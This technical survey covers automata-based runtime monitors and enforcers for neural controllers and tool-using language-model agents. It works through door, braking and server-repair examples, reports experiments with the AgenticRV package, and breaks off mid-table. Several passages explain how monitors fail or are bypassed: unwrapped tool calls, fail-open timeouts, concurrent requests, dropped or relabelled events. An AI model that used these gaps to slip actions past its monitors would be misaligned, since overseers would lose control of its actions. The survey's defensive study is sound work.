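# Timed and visibly pushdown automata as safety monitors for machine-learning components

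## Safety properties, automata and the monitoring of learned controllers

A safety monitor is a small program that runs beside a larger system, reads the system's inputs and outputs, and reports when together they break a rule. Firewalls and the security kernels of operating systems have long worked this way. The same approach suits a learned controller, a component whose mapping from inputs to outputs was learned in training rather than written by a programmer, such as a neural network that steers a car or a language model that calls software tools. The rule usually takes the form of an automaton, a machine with a set of locations and a table that determines how each new observation moves it from one location to the next. A plain finite automaton handles rules about the order of events. Timed automata add clocks for deadlines, and visibly pushdown automata add a stack for tasks nested inside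 other tasks.

### Why watch a controller from outside

A reviewer can search ordinary software for the line that forbids a dangerous action, but a trained network has no such line. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) cite the slogan "data is the new specification". They infer from it that engineers can reach very high reliability in conventional systems because they have requirements to check against, which are mostly missing for learned components.

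One could still try to prove, before deployment, that no input makes the network violate a single given requirement. This problem is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) traces this result to the work on a verifier called Reluplex. A verifier that always reaches an answer may need exponential time in the worst case, while faster verifiers sometimes give no answer.

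A controller is harder still to verify, because it acts repeatedly and each action changes what it sees next. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied a small version of this loop, a ReLU network four units wide whose output becomes its next input. They asked whether any starting point in a given box ever leads into a given target region, which in a safety check would be the forbidden region. The problem is NP-complete if the maximum number of steps is written in tally marks. If the maximum is written in binary, where a short numeral can stand for a very long run, the problem is complete for NEXP, a class provably harder than NP. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide it. These are worst-case results. The proof builds networks that imitate a Turing machine, which nobody would train as a controller, and any particular controller may be far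 easier to check.

Neural network verification is somewhat easier in practice than in theory. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes an annual contest in which each task combines one network, one property and a time limit. A task might specify an image classifier, a single picture and a permitted amount of noise. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one and gets nothing if time runs out. Seven tools finished the 2025 edition, and the organisers still call neural network verification an open problem. The contest also considers each network alone, outside any control loop with a vehicle. Tools that check a network's actual program code, including floating-point rounding, can handle only smaller networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025)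 puts their upper limit at 64 to 512 neurons.

Testing scales much better but proves less. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) singles out the common mistake of concluding that a network is robust because an attack found no failure. A failed search covers only the inputs it tried. Engineers testing ordinary software can at least measure how much of the program their tests exercised. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that the analogous measures for networks track anything relevant, since a neuron, unlike a program variable, has no clear meaning.

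A monitor checks whether the current run has broken the rule, not whether the rule holds for all inputs, and it can do this without access to the weights. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) presents such a monitor for neural control, tested on a simulated satellite rendezvous, which observes the system's state and assumes no access to the controller. This kind of check gives no guarantee about runs that have not happened, and any error in converting raw signals into symbols carries over into its result.

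### Safety properties and bad prefixes

An event is one observed input or output of the controller, reduced to a symbol and, where needed, a time stamp. The set of possible symbols is the alphabet, written Σ. A trace is the finite sequence of events observed so far. Since a controller has no planned last step, a property P is defined as the set of infinite event sequences that count as correct.

Safety properties are suited to monitoring because every violation occurs at a definite moment and no later event can undo it. Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave the standard definition in *Defining Liveness*. A property P is a safety property if every infinite sequence of events outside P has a finite prefix whose infinite continuations all lie outside P.

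Those first i events form a bad prefix, a finite trace whose every continuation violates the property. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 1999) gives the example of a property that contains only two sequences, 000… and 111…. Any other sequence of zeros and ones contains 01 or 10, and the prefix ending there is bad. A more practical example is the rule that a bus must not move while its door is open. Once the bus has moved with the door open, closing the door does not undo the violation.

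A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite trace has at least one continuation in P. An example is the rule "every request to open the door is eventually granted". However long a passenger has waited, the door could still open, so no finite trace is a bad prefix and a monitor could never report a violation of this rule.

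This restriction excludes fewer requirements than it seems to, because people who ask for "eventually" usually have a time limit in mind. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), gives the example of access to a shared resource. "Nobody is denied the resource for more than a fixed number of seconds" is a safety property, since the bad prefix ends when the limit passes, whereas "nobody is denied the resource forever" is not. Other requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "only events of type A until an event of type B, and B does come" splits into "nothing but A before B" and "B comes eventually". A monitor can catch violations of the first part.

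After each event the monitor gives one of three verdicts: violated, satisfied for good, or undecided. Most rules for controllers have the form "always a", and a monitor can never find these satisfied for good, because that would take an infinite trace to establish. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) holds that the same is true of all safety properties, but some can be satisfied for good after finitely many events. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) gives as a safety property the rule "either a never occurs, or a occurs at the second step". If a does occur at the second step, no later event can break the rule, and the monitor can stop.

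### The finite safety automaton

A deterministic finite safety automaton consists of

- a finite set L of locations, each of which records what the monitor must remember about the past;
- an initial location ℓ₀ in L;
- a finite alphabet Σ of events;
- a transition function δ, which assigns to every location and event one next location;
- a violation location ⊥ in L, with δ(⊥, e) = ⊥ for every event e.

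The last condition makes ⊥ absorbing, so an automaton that enters ⊥ stays there, just as every extension of a bad prefix is also bad. Any transition into ⊥ from another location is a violation transition. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, use nearly the same definition for specifications that guard a learning agent. They divide the locations into safe and unsafe, and forbid transitions from unsafe locations to safe ones. Merging all their unsafe locations into one gives ⊥.

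Suppose a learned controller drives a small bus, and its monitor receives three kinds of event. The events *open* and *close* come from a door sensor and are inputs to the controller. The controller issues the third, *move*, in each control cycle in which it commands the wheels to turn. To check the rule "no motion while the door is open", the monitor needs two working locations, Shut and Ajar, and a violation location. It starts in Shut.

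| Current location | *open* | *close* | *move* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | Ajar | Shut | Shut |
| Ajar | Ajar | Shut | ⊥ |
| ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |

Now let the trace be *move*, *open*, *move*. The first *move* leaves the automaton in Shut, with the verdict undecided. The *open* takes it to Ajar, and the verdict is still undecided. The second *move* triggers the only violation transition in the table, and the verdict becomes violated. The same command was harmless two events earlier because the automaton was in Shut. The monitor's only record of past events is its current location.

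The example also shows that the choice of events determines which violations the monitor can detect. If the bus coasts with its door open without receiving a new *move* command, the automaton never takes the violation transition, because its input includes commands but not wheel movement.

### Why the table needs exactly one entry in each cell

An automaton is deterministic if no location has two transitions for the same event, and complete if every location has a transition for every event. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (2020) uses these two conditions to check whether an algorithm that learns automata from examples has gathered enough examples.

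A deterministic monitor stores one current location and does one lookup per event, so the work per event does not grow as the run gets longer. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next locations, so a program that runs it has to track every location it might be in. Schneider's automata do this by updating a set of locations at each step and rejecting the input once the set is empty.

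An engineer can do this work in advance by building a deterministic automaton whose locations are sets of the original locations, but the result may be enormous. Kupferman and Vardi showed that an automaton that recognises every bad prefix can need exponentially many locations in the size of a nondeterministic automaton for the property, and doubly exponentially many in the length of a formula in linear temporal logic, a common language for such rules. One of their constructions, turned into a rule for a monitor, shows how exponential growth arises. Suppose there are n ordinary symbols and a marker, and the symbol right after the first marker must be an ordinary one that has not occurred before. A nondeterministic automaton can guess the offending symbol early and check for it, which takes about n locations. A monitor that reports every violation at the first possible moment has to record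 which symbols have occurred, and there are 2ⁿ possible sets of them.

Kupferman and Vardi also propose a kind of automaton that requires less computation. It recognises at least one bad prefix of every violating sequence, but perhaps not the shortest. Their example for "always p" raises the alarm one event after p has failed. This delay makes almost no difference when checking a design, which was their purpose, but it may be too long on a moving bus.

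Writing rules directly as small deterministic automata, like the one for the door, avoids much of the blow-up. Schneider recommends using several simple automata instead of one large one. They run side by side, and the system has broken its policy as soon as any of them rejects.

Completeness matters because an empty cell is ambiguous. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, let a missing transition stand for the "bad thing". This convention is compact on paper, but in a monitor that someone has to maintain, an empty cell may mean that the event is forbidden there, that the designer thought it irrelevant, or that the designer forgot it. If the designer of the door monitor had left out *close* in the location Shut, a sensor that repeats its signal would stop the bus under one reading and crash the monitor under another. To fill every cell, the designer must decide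 which events are forbidden and go to ⊥, and which are irrelevant and lead back to the location they came from.

### Monitors and enforcers

A monitor reads the trace and gives a verdict without changing anything. An enforcer may also block, delay or replace events to prevent a violation. On the bus, a monitor sounds an alarm when the controller has commanded motion with the door open. An enforcer, placed between the controller and the motor, withholds that command.

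The same automaton can serve both. In Schneider's scheme, it runs alongside the system it guards and receives each step before the system takes it. If the automaton has a transition for that step, the step goes ahead; otherwise, the mechanism terminates the system. Schneider proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties.

The converse is false, because some safety properties cannot be enforced by halting the system alone. For example, the rule that nobody waits longer than a fixed number of seconds is a safety property, and a monitor with access to the time can detect a violation. Halting the system cannot prevent the violation, because time continues to pass after the halt. If the rule counts the system's own execution steps instead of seconds, halting can prevent it.

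Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) observe in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that in much earlier work on enforcement, the enforcer intervenes only when the trace is about to violate the rule. In a physical system this can be too late, as when a vehicle is one metre from a wall and can no longer brake in time. An enforcer for such a system therefore needs some information about how the environment responds. A shield is an enforcer computed in advance from a safety property and a model of the environment.

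A monitor or enforcer is of little use if the controlled system can tamper with it. Schneider requires that the system be unable to write to the automaton's state, and that the events the automaton receives match what the system actually does.

### What a finite automaton cannot express

The door automaton can detect that *open* came before *move*, but not whether a second or an hour passed between them, since both cases give the same sequence of symbols.

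A finite automaton can check some timing requirements by counting time steps. Waga and colleagues describe a water tank whose valve may change position only if at least three steps have passed since the last change, to protect the hardware. Every time step is an event in this example, so the automaton can count steps by moving through a chain of locations. This is easy for three steps, but a ten-second limit measured in milliseconds would need about ten thousand locations, and changing the limit would require a new automaton. A timed automaton replaces the chain with a clock, a single variable that measures elapsed time.

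Nesting is a harder limit for finite automata. For example, an agent might begin and end subtasks, possibly one inside another, under the rule that it must never end more subtasks than it has begun. No finite automaton can monitor this rule correctly. If an automaton has n locations, then among the n + 1 traces with 0, 1, 2, …, n *begin* events, two traces, with i and j begins (i < j), must lead to the same location. If i + 1 *end* events follow each of them, the first trace breaks the rule and the second does not, but the automaton gives both the same verdict and is therefore wrong about one of them.

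Kfoury (2018), a lecture handout on *regular safety properties*, gives the general criterion that a safety property is regular exactly when its bad prefixes form a regular language, meaning one that some finite automaton recognises. The rule about subtasks does not meet this criterion.

A stack can be useful even if real agents limit how deeply they nest their tasks. Schneider noted that some safety properties need unbounded memory, but he saw no sign that the policies people care about in practice do. A finite automaton is enough for plain counting to a fixed depth, since a limit of ten needs only a dozen locations. It needs far more when each *end* must match the kind of task that began last. With five kinds of task, ten open tasks can form 5¹⁰ different sequences, nearly ten million, and a finite automaton needs a separate location for each, while a stack holds the same information in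 ten entries.

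## Turning a controller's inputs and outputs into events

The bus monitor's events were easy to define because a door sensor already reports *open* and *close*. Most controllers produce data that must first be turned into events. For example, a monitor for a camera-based car controller might check that the car brakes soon after a pedestrian appears. Its alphabet is *ped*, *brake* and *accelerate*, but the camera delivers pixels and the controller issues pedal positions. Similarly, a monitor for a language-model agent that repairs faults on a company's servers by calling software tools might check that every repair follows a human approval. The agent produces text and structured requests, and somebody has to decide which of them count as *approve* and *repair*.

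### Where to read the signals

In *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues wrap a physical system's controller in a monitor that reads the sensor values going in and the actuator commands coming out. They place the monitor as close to the actuators as possible, which for an artificial pancreas means inside the insulin pump. A monitor further upstream would miss any changes that a fault or an attacker made to a command later on.

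For the car, this determines where *brake* and *accelerate* come from. *Ped* is harder because no sensor measures pedestrians, so some component has to find them in the image. A network that maps images straight to driving commands need not report pedestrians, but some do. The experiments in *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) use TransFuser++, a learned driving model that exposes the object detections and lane estimates it makes while computing a command.

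*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, a Python package that monitors agents by collecting events from several places at once. It has adapters for LangGraph, a library that runs an agent as a graph of steps, for MCP, a protocol for calling external tools, and for A2A, a protocol for messages between agents. An adapter can report an operation passively, or it can hold the operation until the monitors return their verdicts, which is the only way to block it. AgenticRV does not record anything that bypasses the adapters. In one of Ferrando's examples, the application contacts its language model through a plain web client, so AgenticRV records the tool calls but no model events.

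### From raw values to symbols

AgenticRV first converts every observation into a canonical event ⟨ι, a, k, t, d⟩: an identifier, the adapter it came from, its kind, a time stamp and its data. For each monitor, a projection function then selects the fields that the monitor may see, and an abstraction function maps them to a symbol in the monitor's alphabet. Either function may discard the event. Applying both to each event of a trace τ, and deleting the discarded ones, gives the sequence obs(τ) that the monitor reads.

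For the server-repair agent, the projection passes 17 fields and explicitly withholds four raw ones. The abstraction uses the tool's name, the phase of the call and five true-or-false fields that the application supplies. Approval becomes true only when the approval tool has completed successfully, so the model cannot make it true by writing that someone approved.

Numerical signals must be compared with thresholds to become events, and they often need some arithmetic first. The insulin rules of Zhou and colleagues refer to actions such as *increase insulin* and *keep insulin*, but the pump receives doses, so their monitor computes the slope of the dose over a window of samples. The monitor also needs the "insulin on board", the amount still active in the body. No sensor measures this, so the monitor estimates it from past doses, whose effect peaks after, for example, 75 minutes and then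 declines to zero. Under one rule, *keep insulin* is unsafe when blood glucose is below target and falling while insulin on board exceeds a limit and is still rising.

*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021), an earlier paper by the same group, fits the limit for each patient to simulated runs with injected faults. Other methods learn the whole rule from recorded traces. In simulations with 20 patient profiles, this monitor's F1 score, which combines missed hazards and false alarms, was up to 1.4 times that of the baseline monitors. Its corrective actions succeeded in 54% of cases. The later study added a driving system and reports a gain of up to 4.7 times. Neither study describes the controllers it tested as learned, so these results support monitoring through inputs and outputs in general but do not show how well it works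 on a neural network.

Thresholds also trade one error for another. Suppose the pedestrian detector gives each camera frame a score, and the monitor receives *ped* when the score exceeds 0.5 in two successive frames. Requiring two frames filters out false detections that last only one. At ten frames a second, it also delays every real detection by a tenth of a second, and a pedestrian detected only in every other frame never produces an event. In an agent, an event may depend on whether a report contains confidential material, and a language model is sometimes used instead of a threshold to classify the report.

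### Order, loss and repetition

AgenticRV records events in the order they arrive, which may differ from the order of their time stamps. The runtime numbers the events and keeps one queue per monitor. If an event is lost, it marks the monitor as out of sync. This works with a central collector, but when several parts of a program run at once, the recorded order may be one that never occurred. *Sound Concurrent Traces for Online Monitoring Technical Report* (2024) warns that the verdicts are then unsound. Developers can force the actions into an order, which reduces concurrency, or leave them concurrent and accept inconsistent verdicts.

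*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) defines four ways the channel between system and monitor can damage a trace: it can lose an event, repeat one, swap two neighbours or replace one event with another. The paper mentions two examples from practice, messages from the Mars Science Laboratory that arrive out of order and drones whose dropped telemetry causes spurious readings. The door automaton of the previous section responds quite differently to each kind of damage.

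| Damage | What happened | What the monitor received | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | *open, close, move* | *open, open, close, move* | undecided, correct |
| Loss | *open, close, move* | *open, move* | violated, false alarm |
| Swap | *open, close, move* | *open, move, close* | violated, false alarm |
| Replacement | *open, move* | *close, move* | undecided, missed violation |

Duplicate events never cause errors in this automaton, because from every location a second copy of an event leads to the same location as the first. They can cause errors in an automaton that counts. Errors in time stamps also matter once the automaton has clocks.

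### When the events keep enough information

Any abstraction throws something away, and the engineer needs to know whether the rest is enough. Ferrando gives an exact condition. Let H be the set of traces that can occur in the deployment, and let b(τ) be the correct answer for a trace τ, for example 0 if it breaks the rule and 1 if it does not. The observation function obs is sufficient for b on H if, for all τ and τ′ in H,

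obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

An exact monitor is a function b̂ from observed sequences to answers with b(τ) = b̂(obs(τ)) for every trace τ in H. Such a function exists if and only if obs is sufficient, meaning that any two traces in H with the same observed sequence have the same answer.

Suppose b̂ exists and obs(τ) = obs(τ′). Then b(τ) = b̂(obs(τ)) = b̂(obs(τ′)) = b(τ′), so obs is sufficient. For the other direction, suppose obs is sufficient. For each observed sequence w, pick any trace τ in H with obs(τ) = w and let b̂(w) = b(τ). By sufficiency, every such τ gives the same value, so b̂ is well defined and correct on every trace.

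Here is an observation that fails. The agent works on two incidents, A and B, and may send a report about an incident only after someone has approved that incident. Compare

- approve A, report A, which is allowed;
- approve A, report B, which breaks the rule.

If the abstraction drops the incident's name, the monitor reads *approve, report* in both traces. It must then give both the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them, and a larger automaton or a stack would not help. Keeping the name fixes this, as does running a separate monitor for each incident. A monitor without the name can still be safe by rejecting both reports, but this blocks the legitimate one.

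Sufficiency also depends on which answers the monitor must distinguish. An observation may be enough to recognise every bad prefix but not enough to separate "satisfied for good" from "undecided". The condition concerns only information, so meeting it does not provide a way to build b̂ or guarantee that b̂ needs no more memory than a finite automaton has.

Events that look irrelevant can matter because the rule counts them. One of Ferrando's rules permits a repair only if an approval occurred at most six steps earlier, where each attempted tool call and each successful completion is one step. Suppose the agent obtains an approval, runs three diagnostic tools and then requests a repair. The diagnostics take six steps, so the request comes seven steps after the approval and the monitor rejects it. An engineer might well filter out the diagnostics to save work, since they have nothing to do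 with approvals. The request would then come one step after the approval, and the monitor would permit it. Dropping only the diagnostic attempts would shorten the distance to four steps, and the monitor would still permit the repair.

The safest fix is to map such events to a neutral symbol that still advances the count. If there are too many to send, the stream can carry a number in their place, which preserves how many events occurred but not which ones. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) studies monitors for such streams, in which the symbol 2 may stand for any two events that the channel dropped. If the engineer meant "a recent approval" in minutes, the rule should measure time instead of counting steps.

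### Attempted and completed actions

A request to delete a database and the deletion itself are different events: if an enforcer blocks the request, the deletion never happens. An automaton that treats attempted actions as completed will get stuck.

Suppose an enforcer on the bus uses the door automaton and withholds commands whenever the automaton is in ⊥. If the controller issues *move* while the door is open, the automaton enters ⊥ and the enforcer withholds the command, so the bus stays where it is. When the door closes and the controller issues *move* again, the command is safe. But ⊥ is absorbing, so the enforcer withholds this command and every later one. Ferrando calls this fail-stop behaviour. The verdict is correct in that a forbidden attempt did occur, but it is useless for deciding whether to allow the next request.

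Resetting the automaton to its initial location after each block is dangerous. The door automaton's initial location is Shut, so after a reset it would allow the next *move* even though the door is still open. In an agent, a reset could likewise erase the record that someone has withdrawn an approval.

Ferrando's solution is to check whether an effect is permitted before releasing it. Let u be the sequence of completed effects, x the effect now waiting, and L the set of permitted sequences, where L contains the empty sequence and every prefix of each of its members. The gate releases x exactly when ux, the sequence u followed by x, belongs to L. In the door example, the enforcer looks up the automaton's transition for *move* before releasing the command. If the transition leads to ⊥, the enforcer drops the command and the automaton stays in Ajar, from which a later *close* takes it to Shut.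 Sensor events such as *close* always advance the automaton, since no enforcer can block them. A second monitor can keep the absorbing location and record the forbidden attempts for an auditor.

A gate of this kind prevents every violation under four conditions:

1. Every effect passes through a point where an adapter can hold it.
2. Decisions and effects happen one at a time, so the gate checks the true u.
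3. The gate answers before the operation proceeds, and it rejects every x for which ux is outside L.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the gate, stops the operation, and the adapter really carries out the block.

The proof is by induction. The empty sequence is in L. If u is in L, blocking a request leaves u unchanged, and releasing x extends u to ux, which is also in L. The sequence of completed effects is therefore always in L.

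Each condition can fail in an ordinary deployment. An unwrapped tool call violates the first, and a setting that lets operations through when a monitor times out violates the fourth. Violations of the second are easy to overlook. Suppose a rule allows one restart per incident and the agent sends two restart requests at once. If the gate checks both before either has finished, it finds no earlier restart in the history and allows both, so the server restarts twice.

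### What the AgenticRV experiments found

In the main experiment, Ferrando gave the repair agent two monitors. One used Reelay, an existing tool for temporal logic, and checked that each repair came at most six steps after an approval and at most three after a backup checkpoint. Both limits count steps, so a finite automaton could also enforce them. This monitor also rejected any report that the application had marked as containing a secret. The other monitor received only a report's destination and text. It compared the destination with a list of permitted addresses and searched the text for a string that marks a secret key. Ferrando ran seven scripted action sequences with each monitor alone, with both and with neither. The sequences contained 34 requests, six of them unsafe. All four arrangements allowed the 28 safe requests but differed in how many unsafe ones they let through.

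| Monitors in use | Unsafe requests that got through |
|---|---|
| Neither | all six |
| Reelay | two |
| Report monitor | two |
| Both together | none |

When used alone, Reelay let through a report to a forbidden address, which it could not detect, and a secret report that the application had wrongly marked as harmless. In the second case, the temporal monitor correctly processed an event that was itself wrong. The other monitor caught the secret report because it checked the text directly.

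A second experiment tested the incident rule from the earlier example, with approvals arriving through LangGraph and reports leaving through MCP. With full observations, the monitors blocked all six unsafe reports and permitted both safe ones. After Ferrando erased the incident names, one unsafe report went out. When the temporal monitor received only the MCP events, it blocked both safe reports because those events did not include the approvals.

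No language model chose the actions in these two experiments. Ferrando also ran a small model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, through four scenarios. Three of them required the monitor to block a request, and it blocked the intended request each time. He treats these runs as illustrations. They don't measure how often an agent would attempt something unsafe, or how often a monitor would stop it in practice.

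The overhead was small compared with the time a typical call to a language model takes. A guarded tool call took 0.30 milliseconds with no monitors and 1.17 milliseconds with eight. Those monitors returned an answer immediately, so the figures include the time to collect and distribute events but not to check them.

### When the detector misses the pedestrian

The driving monitor depends on *ped*, which usually comes from a learned detector. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the monitor's verdict is correct for the trace it receives, but that trace is wrong. The sufficiency condition applies here too, with the trace now covering what happened on the road. A street with an unseen pedestrian produces the same events as an empty street, but driving on breaks the rule only if the pedestrian is there.

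In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. It then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and later between "bicycle" and "other". It never classified her as a pedestrian, so a monitor with the rule "brake within one second of *ped*" would have reported "undecided" up to the collision.

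A broader rule about any object in the car's path would have done little better. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her tracking history, and it often predicted that she would stay where she was. It placed her partly in the car's path 1.5 seconds before impact and fully in it 1.2 seconds before, when the system's permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. It then suppressed braking for another second, a delay Uber had introduced because of concerns about false alarms.

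More recent systems still fail to react to some pedestrians. In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety describes tests in which three production cars approached a dummy at 25 mph in the dark or under weak lighting. Two of the cars hit it in 84% and 88% of the runs, and neither slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs. The third avoided it in every run but one. The tests measured braking, so they do not establish how many of the failures began in detection. Performance is also improving. In tests by the American motoring organisation AAA, such systems avoided none of the night-time impacts in 2019 and 60% in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*.

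One option is to take the event from a second sensor and an algorithm simple enough to analyse. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a geometric algorithm that groups the points returned by a lidar, a laser range sensor. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings, so more distant obstacles must be taller. This bound also determines the maximum speed at which the car can still stop within the guaranteed detection distance. *Perception Simplex* (2022) uses the detector in a safety layer that brakes when the learned system misses an obstacle.

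Bansal and colleagues (2026) tested this layer in a driving simulator. They simulated TransFuser++ missing a parked obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road. In ten runs with the obstacle in the car's lane, the car collided every time under the learned model alone and never with the safety layer. The guarded car stopped in front of the obstacle, where the researchers ended the run, so it completed none of its routes. With the obstacle harmlessly in the next lane, the older safety layer still braked so often that the car finished only one route in ten. When the layer could use the learned model's lane estimate to judge whether an obstacle mattered, the car finished seven.

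The guarantee assumes that no sensor fails and that obstacles stand still or move away. The woman in Tempe was crossing the road, so the guarantee would not have covered her. The detector also reports only that something is there, so it can supply the event *obstacle* but not *ped*, which a rule needs if it treats pedestrians differently from parked cars.

A safety layer that relies on learned outputs, such as the lane estimate, may be affected by their faults. Bansal and colleagues allow it to use a learned function only if neither that function nor the obstacle detector feeds into the other. They forbid outputs from earlier stages that feed the learned detector, since one fault there could make both detectors miss an obstacle. But their definition of independence still allows two functions to share a source of error. In an end-to-end network, a fault in shared layers could corrupt both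 the lane estimate and the obstacle detection, and the guarantee does not cover that case.

Another option is to write rules only about signals that a sensor measures directly, as Zhou and colleagues mostly do. Their driving rules use headway time, which is the distance to the car in front divided by one's own speed, so a gap of 30 metres at 15 metres per second is a headway of two seconds. Checking such a rule requires no classifier. But the method relies on other safeguards to protect the sensor data, and it limits what a rule can require. "Do not accelerate when the headway is below two seconds" is easy to check, but it does not cover a person at the kerb who is about to step out.

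A third possibility is to monitor the detector itself. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a method that learns readable fuzzy rules for when a perception component is untrustworthy, and checks them while the car drives. An engineer could turn the result into an event *unsure* and require the car to slow down after it. But the classification behind these rules is often less than 100% accurate, and if the monitor misses both *ped* and *unsure*, its trace again looks like that of an empty road.

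## Writing a deadline as a deterministic timed automaton

Suppose the detector works and the monitor receives *ped* whenever a pedestrian appears. To check that the car then brakes soon enough, the monitor needs a clock. Alur and Dill (1994), in *A theory of timed automata*, add clocks to a finite automaton, so that its next location depends on both the event and its time.

### Clocks, guards and resets

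A timed trace is a finite sequence (e₁, t₁)(e₂, t₂)…(eₙ, tₙ) in which every event has a time stamp and the stamps never decrease. A timed automaton for a safety property consists of

- a finite set L of locations, including an initial location ℓ₀ and a violation location ⊥;
- a finite alphabet Σ of events;
- a finite set X of clocks, each of which holds a non-negative real number;
- a finite set of transitions (ℓ, e, g, r, ℓ′).

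A transition (ℓ, e, g, r, ℓ′) leads from ℓ to ℓ′ when event e occurs and the guard g holds. It resets the clocks in r to zero. A guard compares clocks with constants, as in x ≤ 0.3, and may join comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". As in the door automaton, every transition from ⊥ leads back to ⊥.

Alur and Dill defined their automata over infinite traces. The version above is closer to the finite-trace version in *Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties Revisited* (Pinisetty, Falcone and colleagues, 2014). There, a location is accepting if the traces that end in it satisfy the property and rejecting otherwise, and an automaton can have several rejecting locations, as in the definition by Waga and colleagues. The earlier *Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties* (Pinisetty, Falcone and colleagues, 2012) reduced the rejecting locations of a safety automaton to a single one called Bad, which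 corresponds to ⊥.

The state of a running timed automaton is a pair (ℓ, ν), where ℓ is the current location and ν gives the current value of each clock. The run starts in ℓ₀ with all clocks at zero. If d seconds pass between the previous event and the next event e, the automaton takes one step:

1. Add d to every clock, which gives the values ν + d.
2. Find a transition (ℓ, e, g, r, ℓ′) whose guard g holds for ν + d.
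3. Move to ℓ′ and set the clocks in r to zero.

The new state is (ℓ′, (ν + d)[r := 0]). The automaton checks the guard before it resets any clocks, so one transition can test a clock and restart it.

All clocks advance at the same rate. Alur and Dill compare them to stopwatches that can start at different times but run off the same master clock. Because clock values are real numbers, the automaton has infinitely many possible states, but a monitor only needs to store the current one, which consists of a location and one number per clock. A discrete timed automaton instead counts ticks of a fixed length. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues report that the rounding error in theirs is small and bounded.

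### The braking rule

Suppose that after *ped* the car's controller must issue *brake* within 0.3 seconds, with no *acc* (accelerate) before it. The automaton has one clock, x, and three locations. It is in Free when no detection is waiting for a response and in Pending when one is, with x holding the time since that detection arrived. The third location, ⊥, means the rule has been violated. The designer first lists only the transitions that the rule permits.

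| From | Event | Guard | Reset | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | *ped* | none | x | Pending |
| Free | *brake* | none | none | Free |
| Free | *acc* | none | none | Free |
| Pending | *ped* | none | none | Pending |
| Pending | *brake* | x ≤ 0.3 | none | Free |

The violation transitions then follow mechanically, by a construction that Alur and Dill use to complete an automaton. For a location ℓ and an event e, let g₁, …, gₖ be the guards of the listed transitions from ℓ on e. The transition from ℓ to Violation on e gets the guard

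¬(g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₖ),

which holds exactly when none of the permitted guards does. A missing guard counts as "true".

In Free, each of the three events has a guard that always holds. Its negation never holds, so Free has no violation transitions. Pending has no violation transition for *ped* for the same reason. For *brake* in Pending, the negation of x ≤ 0.3 is x > 0.3, so a late *brake* leads to Violation. The list has no transition for *acc* in Pending. A disjunction of no guards is false and its negation is true, so *acc* leads from Pending to Violation at any time.

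This settles what an empty cell means, but any event the designer forgets to list is now treated as forbidden. If the designer had left *brake* out of the entries for Free, braking on an empty road would always raise an alarm. That is the better mistake, since the first test drive would expose it. Published automata often leave these transitions implicit. Pinisetty and colleagues let their automata move to a rejecting trap whenever no transition applies, and *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) omits the failure location from its diagram for clarity.

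The derivation also depends on how tightly the designer wrote the permitted guards. After (*ped*, 1.00)(*ped*, 1.50), the deadline has passed, at 1.30, and no later event can meet it. But the automaton is still in Pending, with the verdict undecided, because *ped* has no guard there. If the designer adds the guard x ≤ 0.3 to the *ped* entry, the derivation produces a third violation transition, for *ped* with x > 0.3, and the alarm comes at 1.50. An alarm at 1.30, when no event occurs, requires a timer outside the automaton.

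### Two traces and the choice of reset

On the trace (*ped*, 1.00)(*brake*, 1.25), the automaton starts in Free with x = 0. When *ped* arrives, x is 1.00, but the transition to Pending has no guard, so the automaton takes it and resets x. When *brake* arrives 0.25 seconds later, x = 0.25 satisfies x ≤ 0.3, so the automaton returns to Free and the verdict stays undecided.

In the second trace, (*ped*, 4.00)(*ped*, 4.20)(*brake*, 4.35), the detector reports the pedestrian twice before the car brakes. The result here depends heavily on which transitions reset the clock, so the table compares the correct automaton with one that also resets x on *ped* in Pending.

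| Event | Reset only on leaving Free | Reset on every *ped* |
|---|---|---|
| (*ped*, 4.00) | Pending, x = 0 | Pending, x = 0 |
| (*ped*, 4.20) | Pending, x = 0.20 | Pending, x = 0 |
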